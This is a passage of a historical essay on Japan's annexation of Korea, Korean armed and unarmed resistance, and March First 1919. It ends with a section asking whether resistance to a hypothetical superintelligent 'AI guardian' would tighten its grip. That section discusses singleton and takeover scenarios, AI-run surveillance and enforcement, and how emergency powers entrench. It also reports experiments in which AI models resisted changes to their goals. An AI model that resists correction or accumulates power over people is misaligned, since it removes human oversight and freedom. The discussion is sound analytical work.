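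Sone thought he had permission to go slowly on annexation. By one account, he, Itō and Katsura made a secret agreement in 1909 to wait seven or eight years and see how things developed. This is hard to reconcile with Katsura's letter to Yamagata that April, unless Katsura was telling each man what he wanted to hear.

More than a year passed between the cabinet's decision and the annexation treaty. The historian Matsuda Toshihiko argues that, among the causes within Japan and Korea, the strength of Korean resistance was the main reason Japan could not act decisively. He stresses that Sone hesitated because he thought the situation in Korea was dangerous.

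The dispute came into the open when the Iljinhoe submitted its petition for union on 4 December 1909. Sone feared that the petition would set off unrest among the society's opponents, and had the Korean prime minister reject it. Katsura, who was travelling, approved the rejection. Terauchi, who had known about the petition in advance, was furious, and on 8 December he persuaded Katsura to reverse himself. Officials accepted the petition on 16 December. Matsuda thinks the petition mattered because it forced Japan's leaders to settle their disagreement over timing. It is poor evidence of what Koreans wanted. *Neo-Nationalist Interpretations of Japan's Annexation of Korea* (Caprio 2010) describes a Japanese activist who cited the society's campaign as proof that Koreans had asked for annexation, and calls the resulting history skewed.

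During this dispute, Sone took his case to the newspapers, which on 14 December printed his warning that excessively tough policies could quickly bring back trouble and leave Japan "facing a permanent enemy". He told his son that anyone could carry out a military union "just by changing the name on the doorplate". He thought Japan should wait until Koreans accepted assimilation.

Terauchi also feared violence, but he wrote to Katsura that Sone's caution could itself lead to bloodshed and make Japan lose its chance to annex Korea. Sone and Terauchi were both thinking about Korean resistance, so we cannot tell from their fears whether that resistance hastened or delayed annexation.

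Sone was recalled to Tokyo in January 1910, and in March he was still writing to Katsura about his concerns over the preparations. By then Katsura was leaning towards dismissing him. Terauchi replaced Sone in May, on condition that the government move quickly on annexation. According to the National Diet Library's *Japan's Annexation of Korea*, the treaty was based on a memorandum that Katsura is thought to have written for a cabinet meeting on 3 June.

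Sone's resistance therefore delayed annexation by a few months at most, since he could hold out only while Katsura tolerated it. The uprising may have delayed it for longer if Katsura was also waiting for the fighting to end. Katsura did act when the fighting was nearly over, after clashes had fallen from 343 in the spring of 1909 to 50 a year later, but he had several other reasons to choose 1910.

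### Did the uprising make Japanese rule harsher?

Itō had once imagined a much milder form of rule. In an undated note, which Kubo places before November 1905, he sketched a Korean parliament with a lower house of ten members from each of eight provinces and an upper house of fifty from the old elite. A cabinet of Koreans would govern under a Japanese viceroy. Even under a viceroy, Koreans would have had far more say than they did after 1910, when the country had no parliament and gendarmes policed the villages.

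The uprising helped the army's version win. It gave the gendarmerie thousands of men, discouraged Itō and made Sone's patience look weak to his critics. But the idea of a military government predated the uprising, as Ijichi had proposed one in 1904. Terauchi had been Katsura's first choice for Resident-General in 1909, when the alternative was a civilian. Without an uprising, the army would probably have had a smaller role in governing Korea, though Terauchi might still have gone there.

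### An Jung-geun

An Jung-geun, who killed Itō, had fought as a guerrilla. He left Korea after seeing the disbandment in Seoul and reached the Russian Far East in October 1907. In July 1908 he commanded one of the exile bands that crossed the Tumen River into Hamgyeong. Park Min-young describes how An's men killed four Japanese soldiers near the border, then overran a gendarmerie post and took prisoners. An released the prisoners over his comrades' objections because he thought international law required it.

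Later that month the Japanese routed his force near Hoeryeong. He took about a month to get back to Russia, where his friends could hardly recognise him. In early 1909 he and eleven others each cut off the end of a ring finger as a pledge to fight for independence. None of the other eleven took part in the killing.

On 26 October 1909 An shot Itō at the railway station in Harbin, where Itō had gone to meet the Russian finance minister, Vladimir Kokovtsov. An said throughout his interrogation and trial that he had acted as a Righteous Army soldier in a war of independence, and he asked to be treated as a prisoner of war. The Japanese court at Port Arthur instead condemned him to death for murder, and he was executed on 26 March 1910.

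His claim had some basis. He had held a command in a military campaign and had himself applied the rules of war to Japanese captives. But Itō was an elderly civilian who no longer held office in Korea, and An's unit had broken up more than a year earlier. In any case, Japan had a strong reason to reject the claim. In June 1908 Itō had told Japanese officers in Korea that the uprising was a "local disturbance" in peacetime, and that calling it a civil war would allow other countries to recognise the rebels as belligerents.

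Itō had agreed to annexation six months before An killed him, and had resigned four months before his death. The cabinet had also decided on annexation before he died, in July. Some writers still thought later that An had killed the one man who might have saved Korea. In 1922 the American journalist E. Alexander Powell wrote, in an article quoted by the history site Old Tokyo, that Itō's patient administration was just beginning to show results when he died, and that Japan then turned to a policy of "blood and iron".

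Itō's assassination could still have changed the date of annexation. It removed a statesman who might have urged delay, and it angered the Japanese public. Around November, Katsura also began pressing Sone to come home. But in early December, six weeks after the shooting, Katsura was still willing to see the petition for union rejected. This suggests that Itō's death alone had not persuaded him to hurry.

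The shooting also interrupted Japan's diplomacy. According to a 2009 Korean article on its diplomatic background, Japan had hastily arranged the talks with Kokovtsov to settle disputes with Russia and strengthen its hold on Korea and Manchuria. The shooting ended the talks. Any delay was probably short, because the United States soon gave Russia and Japan a reason to work together.

### The consent of the great powers

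Japan's protectorate over Korea depended on acceptance by Britain, the United States and Russia, as Katayama (2009) notes in a study of British and Japanese diplomacy over the Hague mission. Annexation raised new problems for these powers because it would end their own treaties with Korea.

Russia was the most important obstacle to annexation. In an agreement with Japan in July 1907, it promised not to obstruct the further development of Japan's relations with Korea, but the agreement did not mention annexation. The historian Moriyama Shigenori considers Russia's refusal to approve annexation the main reason Japan did not annex Korea that year. Many accounts of the delay after July 1909 also mention a border dispute with China over Gando, which Japan settled that September. Leaving the dispute unresolved might have given other powers an excuse to intervene.

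Late in 1909 the American secretary of state, Philander Knox, proposed putting the railways of Manchuria under international control. Japan and Russia each owned a large railway there, and both refused. In May 1910, according to British records cited by Lone, the Russian foreign minister was still warning Japan's envoy against annexing Korea. The envoy would put on "a bulldog expression" whenever the subject came up. Japan and Russia signed a new agreement on 4 July, seven weeks before the annexation treaty.

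This explains the date of annexation better than the uprising does. By January 1910 the fighting was almost over and Sone had left, yet Japan waited another seven months to annex Korea while it reached an agreement with Russia. Domestic ambition may also have played a part. Hara Takashi, a party leader who later became prime minister, wrote in his diary that Katsura's haste came entirely from a wish for personal glory, though Hara was Katsura's political rival.

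Foreign consent does not explain why Japan wanted to turn a protectorate it already controlled into a possession. It also may not have been fully separate from the uprising as a cause. Itō insisted on calling the war a local disturbance, which shows that he feared other countries would get involved. The uprising could have delayed annexation if it made foreign governments less willing to consent, but there is little sign that any of them changed policy because of it.

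### How historians divide

Historians disagree most about Itō. Kubo lists three dates they have proposed for when he accepted annexation: May 1904, when Tokyo set its policy for Korea; April 1907, when he raised the subject during the Russian negotiations; and shortly before he met Katsura and Komura in April 1909. The uprising that followed the disbandment could have changed his mind only if the last date is right.

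Nikai Hiroyuki reviewed this research for the magazine *Ajiken World Trend* (2010) and found that Japanese contributors to a 2009 joint volume tended not to see Itō Hirobumi as an annexationist, while Korean contributors tended to. Itō Yukio, one of the volume's editors, thinks that until at least May 1907 Itō Hirobumi planned to rule Korea without annexing it. Bang Kwang-seok gives the usual Korean view, that Itō Hirobumi had always accepted the possibility of annexation.

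Yet the Korean contributors also give resistance an important role. Bang thinks that fierce opposition from late 1907 showed Itō the limits of the protectorate and moved him towards annexation. Lee Sung-hwan dates the change to around the treaty of July 1907 and attributes it to the growing national movement and the danger of foreign intervention. In an earlier essay, Lee (2004) wrote that Japan's victory over Russia had already meant the colonisation of Korea. The two positions are compatible if the victory made colonisation certain and the resistance affected how Japan carried it out.

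Among Japanese historians, Moriyama thinks that Itō aimed at a form of Korean self-government, saw annexation as a last resort, and changed his mind because of criticism at home and fear of foreign interference. Ogawara Hiroyuki argues that Itō was never really a defender of the protectorate. He sees the system set up in July 1907 as a step towards annexation on Itō's own terms, with Korea as a self-governing colony. In his account, this plan failed because Korean society would not accept it. Ogawara's explanation gives Koreans more influence than Moriyama's, but it includes ordinary people's rejection of Japanese rule as well as the guerrilla war.

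Other historians disagree about whether Japan had a plan. Fujimura treats annexation as the completion of a process that began with Japan's first wartime agreement with Korea in 1904. According to *AAS 2010* (2010), a conference report on the blog Frog in Well, Peter Duus sees a series of ad hoc decisions, with no coherent long-range plan until after the war with Russia. At the same conference, Asano Toyomi cited Itō's legal reforms and his proposal for a federation as evidence that colonial rule was not inevitable. The blog's reporter was unconvinced, partly because Itō had also disbanded the army and violently suppressed the guerrillas.

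Hilary Conroy, whose 1960 book remains a starting point for work in English, thought Japan was driven mainly by security concerns. In Caprio's summary of his argument, Japan feared that a rival would take Korea first. Lone puts more weight on Korean attitudes. In his account, Japan tried to copy Britain's discreet control of Egypt but met broad hostility. Without rapid improvements to win Koreans over, it had to rely on expensive soldiers and police.

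*Politics of Annexation* (2022), a chapter in a history of colonial Korea, rejects the idea that every Japanese action since 1876 was a step towards annexation. But it gives the uprising little importance, calling the Righteous Armies "quite insignificant from a military point of view". In its account, Japan was mainly concerned with its relations with other powers.

That is a fair judgement of the insurgents' military chances, but they could affect Japanese policy without threatening Japan's hold on Korea. A few dozen men could stop a tax collector from reaching a county, and Itō could not carry out reforms in counties that were unsafe for his officials to enter. Bang and Matsuda are therefore right to look for political effects that the casualty figures do not show.

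### What the dates leave open

Between September 1909 and January 1910, Japan settled the Gando dispute, broke the resistance in South Jeolla, lost Itō to an assassin, received the Iljinhoe petition and joined Russia in opposing Knox's plan. Any of these events could have helped persuade Katsura that the proper time had come. They happened too close together for their order to show how much each one mattered.

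The dates also can't show what Itō would have done if Korea had been peaceful. If taxes had come in and his reforms had worked, he could have told Katsura in April 1909 that annexation was unnecessary, and his standing would have made this hard to ignore. But he was 67, and his chosen successor gave way within months. Yamagata and Terauchi would still have wanted annexation, and Russia would still have had its own reasons to reach an agreement over Manchuria.

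Japan would therefore most likely have annexed Korea even without the uprising, perhaps a few years later. Annexation could also have come sooner. In 1908 the Japanese army was busy in the countryside and Itō was warning Tokyo about determined resistance, which gave supporters of annexation one reason to wait.

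## Did Koreans who resisted without arms fare better?

Koreans who resisted without weapons were far less likely to die than Righteous Army fighters, but before 1910 they were no more successful at keeping Korea independent. Japan censored their newspapers, required their schools to be licensed and prosecuted their leaders. They won their one large concession in 1919, nine years after annexation, when demonstrations across the country led Japan to end gendarmerie rule.

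### Schools, societies and the national debt

After the treaty of 1905, many educated Koreans concluded that their country had lost its independence because it was weak. They published newspapers, opened schools, and formed societies to promote industry and learning. Historians call this the self-strengthening movement. *First Steps Towards Assimilation*, a study of Japanese-run education in Korea, describes a wave of private "patriotic" and Christian schools. Many of the Korean elite feared that a Japanese-run system would weaken patriotism. By 1910 there were more than 2,000 private schools.

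The movement's largest campaign began in Daegu in January 1907, six months before the disbandment. The Korean government owed 13 million won, largely to Japan, and according to The Asia Business Daily, the campaign aimed to restore sovereignty by having citizens pay off the debt. The organisers calculated that the whole population could raise roughly that sum by giving up tobacco for three months. Kim Ji-myung (2019), in *Archive to revive 1907 Korea*, calls the campaign the first nationwide voluntary fundraising by Koreans. Women, including *kisaeng* (professional entertainers), took a leading part.

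According to Wikipedia's *National Debt Repayment Movement*, the campaign had collected 190,000 won at its height in 1908, about 1.5% of the debt. That July, the police arrested Yang Gi-tak, a newspaper editor who helped manage the donations, on embezzlement charges. A court acquitted him, but by then donors had lost confidence and the campaign faded. Even full repayment would have left the protectorate treaties in force.

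### The laws against newspapers, meetings and schools

| Date | Measure | Armed resistance at the time |
|---|---|---|
| November 1905 | Police arrest the president of the *Hwangseong Sinmun*, a Seoul newspaper, and suspend it | Scattered bands |
| Summer 1906 | Japan asks Britain to suppress Ernest Bethell's newspapers | The second rising has just failed |
| 24 July 1907 | Newspaper Law | A week before the disbandment |
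| 27 July 1907 | Security Law | Five days before the disbandment |
| April 1908 | The Newspaper Law extends to foreign-owned papers | The peak of the fighting |
| August 1908 | Private School Ordinance | Fighting starts to decline |
| February 1909 | Publication Law | Fighting continues, mainly in Jeolla |

The Newspaper Law required publishers to obtain a licence, pay a deposit and submit each issue before it went on sale. Under the Security Law, the interior minister could dissolve any association, the police could break up meetings, and inflammatory political speech could lead to flogging or prison. In August 1907 the government used this law to dissolve the Korea Self-Strengthening Society, which had opposed Gojong's abdication. The Private School Ordinance made every private school seek the education ministry's approval and use approved textbooks.

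Most of these curbs would probably have come without the uprising. Japan was already censoring newspapers in 1905, when Jang Ji-yeon of the *Hwangseong Sinmun* was arrested for printing an attack on the protectorate treaty without waiting for the censor's approval. South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has published a translation of another newspaper's editorial on his arrest. The two laws of July 1907 came too early to be a response to the guerrilla war, though the riots and the army mutiny over the abdication may have hastened them. The war more plausibly motivated the measures of 1908.

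Japan tightened the curbs after it had won, which suggests that they were not mainly a wartime measure. The National Library of Korea's *Korean Textbooks over the Years* notes that the colonial government added another layer of censorship after 1910 and that most existing newspapers and magazines ceased publication.

Reformers also lost their leaders. In 1911 the police arrested hundreds of men, many of them northern Christians, and accused them of plotting to kill Terauchi. The police tortured suspects, and a court convicted 105 of them. An appeal court later cleared all but six. The six included Yang Gi-tak, a founder of the New People's Association. The arrests destroyed this secret reform society.

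### The trials of Ernest Bethell

Japan could not simply close Bethell's *Daehan Maeil Sinbo*, because Bethell, as a British subject in Korea, answered only to British courts. On 27 July 1907, the date of the Security Law, the paper called the Resident-General an "uncrowned king", according to *Korean People's Awareness of Japan's Aggression*, on the South Korean foreign ministry's website.

Japan therefore turned to Britain for help. In the summer of 1906, McKenzie writes, Japanese officials translated some of the paper's articles for the British government and asked it to suppress Bethell's journals. Britain issued new rules for its journalists in the region early in 1907. That October, Bethell received a summons on a Saturday for a hearing on Monday, which left no time to bring in a lawyer from Shanghai or Kobe. The British consul-general, Henry Cockburn, judged the case and would not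 let him ask who was behind it.

Six of the eight articles in evidence dealt with the fighting. Cockburn found that Bethell was likely to cause a breach of the peace, and bound him over for £300 to behave well for six months. The paper told readers it could no longer publish reports of Japanese reverses.

In June 1908 Bethell stood trial again, this time for sedition. A telegram from London, *Control of Corea*, reported that the Resident-General was prosecuting and that the defence denied Japan's control of Korea. McKenzie records in his later book that a high Japanese official testified that about 20,000 troops were putting down the disturbances and that about half the country was in armed resistance. Japan needed to show the court a large rebellion but play it down in diplomacy, and that same month Itō was telling his officers that the uprising was only a "local disturbance".

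Bethell went to prison for three weeks. Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, defended the prosecution in the House of Commons on 2 July. He said that seditious matter included anything "calculated to excite tumult or disorder", and that it made no difference whether Japan controlled Korea's government (Hansard, 1908). Under a rule this broad, an accurate report of a burned village could be seditious.

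Japan had wanted Bethell silenced before the disbandment, but the uprising gave Britain grounds to charge him. He died in May 1909. The next owner sold the paper a year later, and after annexation it became an organ of the colonial government.

### What the reformers said about the insurgents

Bethell went to prison for encouraging the rebellion, although according to McKenzie he had done his best to discourage it. In one of the articles for which he was convicted in 1907, his English paper lamented the insurgents' "misguided patriotism" and their hopeless struggle, but called it courage of the highest order. Another admitted that insurgents had copied the Japanese in burning houses and killing people.

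The same paper printed a letter from a foreigner who had travelled through the fighting. He had begged villagers to bear their humiliation for some years, learn Western arts and sciences, and trust no foreign power to save them. The villagers listened respectfully but remained determined to fight. Many Korean reformers gave the insurgents similar advice.

The reformers were right that the insurgents were unlikely to win. But their own plan for strengthening the Korean state depended on years of schooling and publishing, and they needed Japan's permission for both. Japan annexed Korea in 1910, three years after the army was disbanded.

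### The emperor's tours

Itō's tours with Emperor Sunjong in early 1909 gave ordinary people a rare chance to show their feelings without breaking the law. *Politics and Pageantry in Protectorate Korea (1905–10)* (2009) concludes that the Residency-General meant the tours to promote unity and cooperation, but that they sparked anti-Japanese nationalism and ended in expressions of resistance. The national flag was one of the main points of contention, and in the north, pupils at some private schools refused to wave the Japanese flag beside the Korean one.

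Refusing to wave a flag was much safer than joining a guerrilla band, but it may have had a similar political effect. If the tours turned Itō towards annexation, as Kubo suspects, then peaceful hostility and the guerrilla war both helped to change his mind. Kim Ji-hyung (2026) lists the Righteous Armies, the debt campaign and Gojong's own resistance together as sources of growing pressure on the protectorate, and their effects are hard to separate.

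### March First, 1919

On 1 March 1919, thirty-three religious leaders issued a declaration of independence in Seoul. Most were Protestants or followers of Cheondogyo, the religion that grew out of Donghak. Gojong had died in January, and crowds were already arriving for his funeral. The organisers pledged non-violence, and students carried the declaration into the streets.

The most familiar figures come from Bak Eun-sik, a nationalist historian in exile. *The Japanese Military and Regular Police's Placement and Suppression* (Kim Myung-hwan, 2021) repeats Bak's count of 2,023,098 people at 1,542 rallies between March and May. The rallies took place in 211 of the country's 232 counties and cities. Bak put the dead at 7,509, the injured at 15,961 and the prisoners at 46,948.

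Like the Japanese army's count of dead insurgents, these totals can't be taken as exact. Bak was gathering reports from abroad for a book against Japanese rule. The Japanese authorities, who had the opposite motive, counted 553 dead. A database that South Korea's National Institute of Korean History completed in 2019 lists up to about a million participants and more than 900 deaths, but it can include only what surviving records mention.

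The worst known killing took place on 15 April at Jeam-ri, a village near Suwon. Soldiers gathered men in the church, shot them and set the building on fire. About 29 people died there and in a neighbouring village. At some protests elsewhere, crowds attacked gendarme and police posts with sticks and stones and, by the official count, killed eight men.

Even so, protesting was much safer than fighting. By Bak's figures, one in 270 participants died. The Japanese army claimed to have killed 17,779 people in the earlier uprising, which would be more than one in six even if 100,000 had fought.

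### The police after August 1919

The gendarme police system had gone "virtually unchanged" from 1910 until March First, according to *The Kempei Police System and Regional Control*. In August 1919 Japan abolished it and put policing under civilians, much as Matsui had urged in 1910. Japan also replaced Governor-General Hasegawa, the general who had disbanded the Korean army, with Admiral Saitō Makoto, who promised "cultural rule". In 1920 the government abolished flogging and licensed new Korean-owned newspapers, including the *Dong-a Ilbo* and the *Chosun Ilbo*.

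The number of police then rose by about half. Kim Myung-hwan counts 7,978 gendarmes on police duty and 5,402 civil police at the time of the protests, or one for every 1,254 Koreans. By the early 1920s there were about 20,000 police, roughly one for every 850. The civil police alone grew nearly fourfold, but that growth includes many gendarmes and auxiliaries who had changed uniform.

McKenzie, writing in 1920, did not believe that the reforms Japan had announced meant any essential change in its plans. He was right about independence, which Japan never offered. Censors could still suspend the new newspapers. Civilians could now legally become Governor-General, but Japan appointed only generals and admirals.

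But Koreans did benefit from the reform, because they could no longer be flogged without trial and could join legal societies and buy Korean newspapers. It loosened the rules for people who did not demand independence, while the larger police force watched for those who did.

Some nationalists thought the gains worthless. Sin Chaeho wrote editorials for the *Daehan Maeil Sinbo* before annexation. His *Declaration of Joseon Revolution* (1923) rejected diplomacy as a way to independence and called for violent struggle.

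### The method or the moment?

The reforms followed an unarmed movement, but 1919 differed from 1907 in other ways that could explain the reforms. Hara Takashi, a party politician who wanted to reduce the army's hold on the colonies, was now prime minister. In October 1919 his government gave Taiwan its first civilian governor-general, although Taiwan had seen no comparable protests that year. Korea might therefore have had some reform without the March First protests, but they probably brought it sooner and made it harder for the army to block.

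Foreign opinion had also changed. Park (2020), in *Debates over Military Use of Koreans before and after the March First*, points to the collapse of the Russian, Austro-Hungarian and Ottoman empires and to Lenin's and Wilson's calls for national self-determination. Japan wanted a declaration of racial equality at the Paris peace conference, so reports of massacres in Korea were especially embarrassing. Missionaries and foreign consuls reached Jeam-ri within days. In 1907, by contrast, the *Daily Mail* had held back McKenzie's account of burned villages to protect Japan, Britain's ally. But the Paris conference still refused to hear the Koreans, as the Hague conference had.

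Koreans were also better organised by 1919. Churches, Cheondogyo congregations and schools could spread a declaration across the country within days, which the Righteous Armies had never been able to do. Many of these schools dated from the self-strengthening years, so the reformers' work before 1910 may have mattered more than its immediate results suggest. Japan had also built a dense network of gendarme posts in response to the armed uprising, and it now used them against the demonstrators.

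Park found that the Japanese army's commanders in Korea responded to unarmed protest by again asking for reinforcements, partly to tighten control and partly to prepare for enlisting Koreans. The army's leaders in Tokyo were reluctant.

A closer comparison is 1920, when Hara was still prime minister. Korean fighters in Gando, across the Manchurian border, defeated Japanese detachments, and Hong Beom-do, the hunter from Hamgyeong, was one of their commanders. Japan sent in a large force that burned villages, and Korean exiles counted more than 3,000 dead. The same government was licensing Korean newspapers that year. This suggests that taking up arms did bring a harsher response. But Gando was Chinese territory, where Japan had no colony to conciliate, and Hara's government had also let troops fire on unarmed crowds in 1919.

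### Evidence from other countries

In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that aimed to overthrow a government, end an occupation or secede. Unarmed campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and armed ones 26%. They argue that this is because more people can join an unarmed campaign, and large, varied crowds make soldiers and officials more likely to stop obeying the government.

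Their results for foreign rule are much weaker. Against occupations and in other campaigns for self-determination, unarmed resistance had only a slight advantage over armed resistance. No unarmed campaign for secession succeeded, compared with four of 41 armed ones. Their explanation of how unarmed campaigns win also accounts for Korea's failure. Most of the soldiers facing the crowds were Japanese and had no relatives in the crowds, and the cabinet in Tokyo needed no Korean votes. Korean auxiliaries made up more than half of the gendarmerie and could have done serious damage by deserting en masse, but they did not.

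Some critics object that the data include only movements that reached a certain size, so peaceful opposition that governments crushed early may hardly appear. Such a dataset would miss cases like Korea's reform societies before 1910. Other critics doubt that the successful campaigns were really peaceful. Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley's *Sticks, Stones, and Molotov Cocktails* (2018) found that riots were associated with political liberalisation in non-democracies. March First, which included attacks on gendarme posts, would be hard to classify as either peaceful or violent.

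Chenoweth updated the findings in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), reporting that fewer than 34% of unarmed revolutions had succeeded since 2010, compared with only 8% of armed ones. Unarmed movements still did better than armed ones, but they were failing more often than before.

Chenoweth also observed that governments rarely survive when 3.5% of the population takes part in a campaign at its peak, and has since named Bahrain's 2011 uprising as an exception. Bak's two million would be 12% of Koreans. That figure adds up three months of rallies, so the peak was lower, but March First was still a very large movement by this standard. Japan still ruled Korea until it lost the Second World War in 1945.

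## Would resistance to an AI guardian tighten its grip?

An AI guardian is a hypothetical AI system, more capable than humans, that holds power over them in the name of protecting them. Nobody has built one, so there is no direct evidence of how one would respond to resistance. Any answer has to rely on arguments about how such a system might work and comparisons with human rulers, such as the Residency-General in Korea.

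### What an AI guardian might look like

The political scientist Robert Dahl used the word "guardianship" for rule by people who supposedly know best. He argued that no identifiable group had ever shown the necessary competence. Rost (2026) points out in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that a superintelligent system might meet Dahl's test of knowledge. But knowing best would not by itself give it a right to rule.

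In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) described a guardian he called an "AI nanny". It would be about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, and it would have worldwide surveillance and a huge force of robots. It would protect people from dangerous technologies while they worked out how to create much more powerful AI safely.

Goertzel meant the nanny to be temporary. Unlike the protectorate treaty of 1905, his plan sets a deadline of 200 years, though he calls the number arbitrary. The nanny would then hand power to a more intelligent AI rather than back to people. A journal version of the proposal, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also considers a nanny that would block more powerful AI forever.

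*AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises several other kinds of guardian imagined by the physicist Max Tegmark. Under the "benevolent dictator", everyone knows that the AI runs society and enforces strict rules, and most people approve. The "protector god" intervenes only in ways that let people feel in control, and hides so well that many doubt it exists. People could hardly organise against a ruler they did not believe in, so the question of resistance mainly concerns guardians that people can see.

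A guardian might also emerge without anyone designing it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that states serve their people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI took over those roles, a state might treat people as "potential threats or inconveniences to be managed". This could happen with no single AI in charge. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and note that people can lose it without any AI gaining it.

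### The argument that resistance would backfire

Resistance backfires if it leaves people under tighter control than they would have faced otherwise. The argument that this would happen under an AI guardian has four premises:

- The guardian treats resistance as a threat to its mandate.
- It can enlarge its means of control.
- No outside party restrains it.
- The powers it takes in an emergency outlast the emergency.

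Each premise has some support from Korea, but an AI might differ from Japan on all four.

### Would it treat resistance as a threat?

Japan treated the Righteous Armies as bandits and as rebels against the Korean emperor it claimed to protect, so it counted fighting them as part of its duty.

Goertzel's nanny could reach a similar position. He would give it a mandate to stop any technology that threatened its ability to carry out its other goals, which would presumably include a rival AI or a device for switching the nanny off. He answers the worry that power would corrupt it by saying that corruption by power is a fact about human psychology, not about intelligent systems in general. He may be right, but a guardian without Terauchi's ambition would still have reason to suppress opponents who obstructed its goals.

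However, the design includes some protection for dissent. The nanny would have a strong inhibition against doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance. It would also have to stay open to suggestions from "intelligent, thoughtful humans" that it was misinterpreting its goals. A guardian built this way might take widespread resistance as evidence that it was wrong, and loosen its control.

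But evidence of an error does not show how to correct it. Itō came to see Korean hostility as a sign that the protectorate was failing, and he then agreed to annexation. A guardian that cared about people could similarly conclude that it had been too gentle. Goertzel admits that the nanny might misinterpret the instruction to be open-minded, and that this problem has no perfect solution. LessWrong's *Nanny AI* records a related objection from Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who suggest that building a safe nanny would require solving most of the problems of building a friendly superintelligence.

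Rost discusses the same difficulty under the name corrigibility, which means accepting correction and shutdown. A system powerful enough to escape its constraints might still accept them because it shares the values behind them, because its design somehow makes escape impossible, or because it concludes that keeping people's trust helps it govern. Nobody has shown how to guarantee any of these in a system that capable.

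Existing AI provides some indirect evidence. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) cites experiments in which AI models resisted attempts to change their goals. Those models governed nobody, and a developer changing a model's goals is very different from a crowd protesting against a ruler. But the results make it unsafe to assume that a guardian would welcome correction.

### Could it enlarge its means of control?

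Japan greatly enlarged its gendarmerie during the uprising, but mostly with Korean recruits whom the Korean government paid.

An AI guardian might not need such help. Kulveit and colleagues note that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security forces, and those people can refuse orders or stand aside while others overthrow the government. Automated forces could remove both dangers. Akashi could never be sure his auxiliaries would stay loyal, but *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) says a regime could secure permanent loyalty much more easily from AI supporters than from human ones.

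Japan had to staff hundreds of gendarmerie posts to watch the Korean countryside. According to *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), AI greatly reduces the money and labour that mass surveillance requires, and supports predictive policing that lets a state repress people before they act.

The closest real data come from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) compares records of local unrest since the early 2010s with government purchases of facial-recognition AI. It finds that unrest led local authorities to buy more of the technology, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. This is good evidence that resistance can lead a government to acquire better tools of control. But human officials made those purchases, so the study provides little evidence about what an AI in charge would do.

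*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues the opposite, that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. Hackers and other AI agents could attack such a state from a distance, and automation could leave many citizens redundant and angry. Loyalty and sacrifice also do not motivate AI agents as they do human supporters. These are serious problems for a human dictator who depends on AI, but they would probably matter less for a guardian that was itself the AI and far more capable than any attacker.

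Such a guardian might have little reason to expand its forces, because it could already watch and stop everyone. Resistance is more likely to cause a build-up when the ruler is strong but still has gaps in its control, as Japan did in the Korean countryside in August 1907.

### Would anyone outside restrain it?

No foreign power helped the Righteous Armies, but Japan still waited for Russia's agreement before annexing Korea.

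A guardian that ruled the whole world would have no foreign power like Russia to consider. In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) uses "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. It could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. In a world of many states, people can emigrate from a badly run country, its neighbours can invade it, and more successful societies can serve as models for reform. Bostrom points out that these protections would not work against a bad singleton, and that good surveillance might keep one in place permanently. Its opponents could not retreat across a border, as Hong Beom-do could to Manchuria.

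Rost considers a guardian that would not be a singleton because it would have authority over only one area, such as checking compliance with treaties, while national and local governments keep everything else. Other governments could then matter as much as they did in 1910. Several AI systems might also check one another, although Rost leaves that case for separate study. Goertzel thought his proposed AI nanny would need either unusual cooperation among the most powerful governments or one party installing it without asking the rest. Cooperating governments might try to attach conditions, but a party acting alone would have little reason to.

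### Would its emergency powers last?

In Korea the enlarged gendarmerie stayed in charge of policing long after the uprising.

Rost finds the same tendency elsewhere. Ancient Rome appointed dictators to handle crises and expected them to step down afterwards, and many modern constitutions allow temporary emergency powers. Such powers have tended to grow and become normal whenever the conditions that kept them in check weakened. A guardian that acted beyond its mandate in a crisis and succeeded would probably win approval for it later.

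But a guardian's mandate can also grow without a crisis. Rost expects legislatures to hand over more and more decisions because the guardian performs well, and disputes over the limits of its authority to be settled in its favour. In both cases the guardian would gain power through cooperation, so people who obeyed it to limit its power could end up increasing it.

Bostrom warns against assuming that a singleton would tend to expand its own powers as large human bureaucracies do. The gendarmerie survived partly because particular men wanted the army to run the colony. An AI might have no such interest and could, in principle, give up its emergency powers as soon as the emergency ended. But the AI would probably also decide when the emergency had ended, and when Akashi was in a similar position, he gave his gendarmes new enemies to look for.

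### Would it have tightened control anyway?

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion also requires that the guardian would have left people freer if they had not resisted. This premise is the hardest to support from Korea's history, because Japan would probably have annexed the country even without the uprising.

A guardian that did not care about people might tighten its control even if nobody resisted. Kulveit and colleagues describe how this could happen. States that live on oil revenue tend to listen less to their citizens because they don't depend on them for taxes. A state that lived on the output of AI could drift the same way. It might take away civil liberties simply because it had little to lose by doing so, and people would then gain nothing by keeping quiet.

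The backfire argument is therefore strongest for a guardian that is committed enough to its mandate to leave obedient people alone but won't treat their objections as a reason to change course. Such a system is possible, but there is no good way to estimate how likely it is compared with one that listens or one that does not care.

The philosopher Philip Pettit's theory of freedom gives another reason to doubt that obedience would keep people free. In this theory, which Rost applies to AI, people are unfree whenever someone has uncontrolled power to interfere in their lives, even if that power goes unused. People under a guardian that nobody could overrule would already be unfree in this sense before anyone resisted. Resistance could still make their lives much worse. Koreans had lost control of their government by July 1907, but Japanese troops burned Jecheon only after the uprising began.

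### Refusing early

Some writers put more weight on whether people can refuse a system before it becomes powerful. In *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, Mei and Broyde (2025) object that when governments use algorithms to allocate welfare and process immigration claims, as they already do, people's rights take effect only after an algorithm has harmed them. They want local bodies, such as tenant councils and tribal governments, to be able to reject such systems. They also want individuals to have a constitutional right to refuse them when there is a credible threat of interference, even if no harm has occurred.

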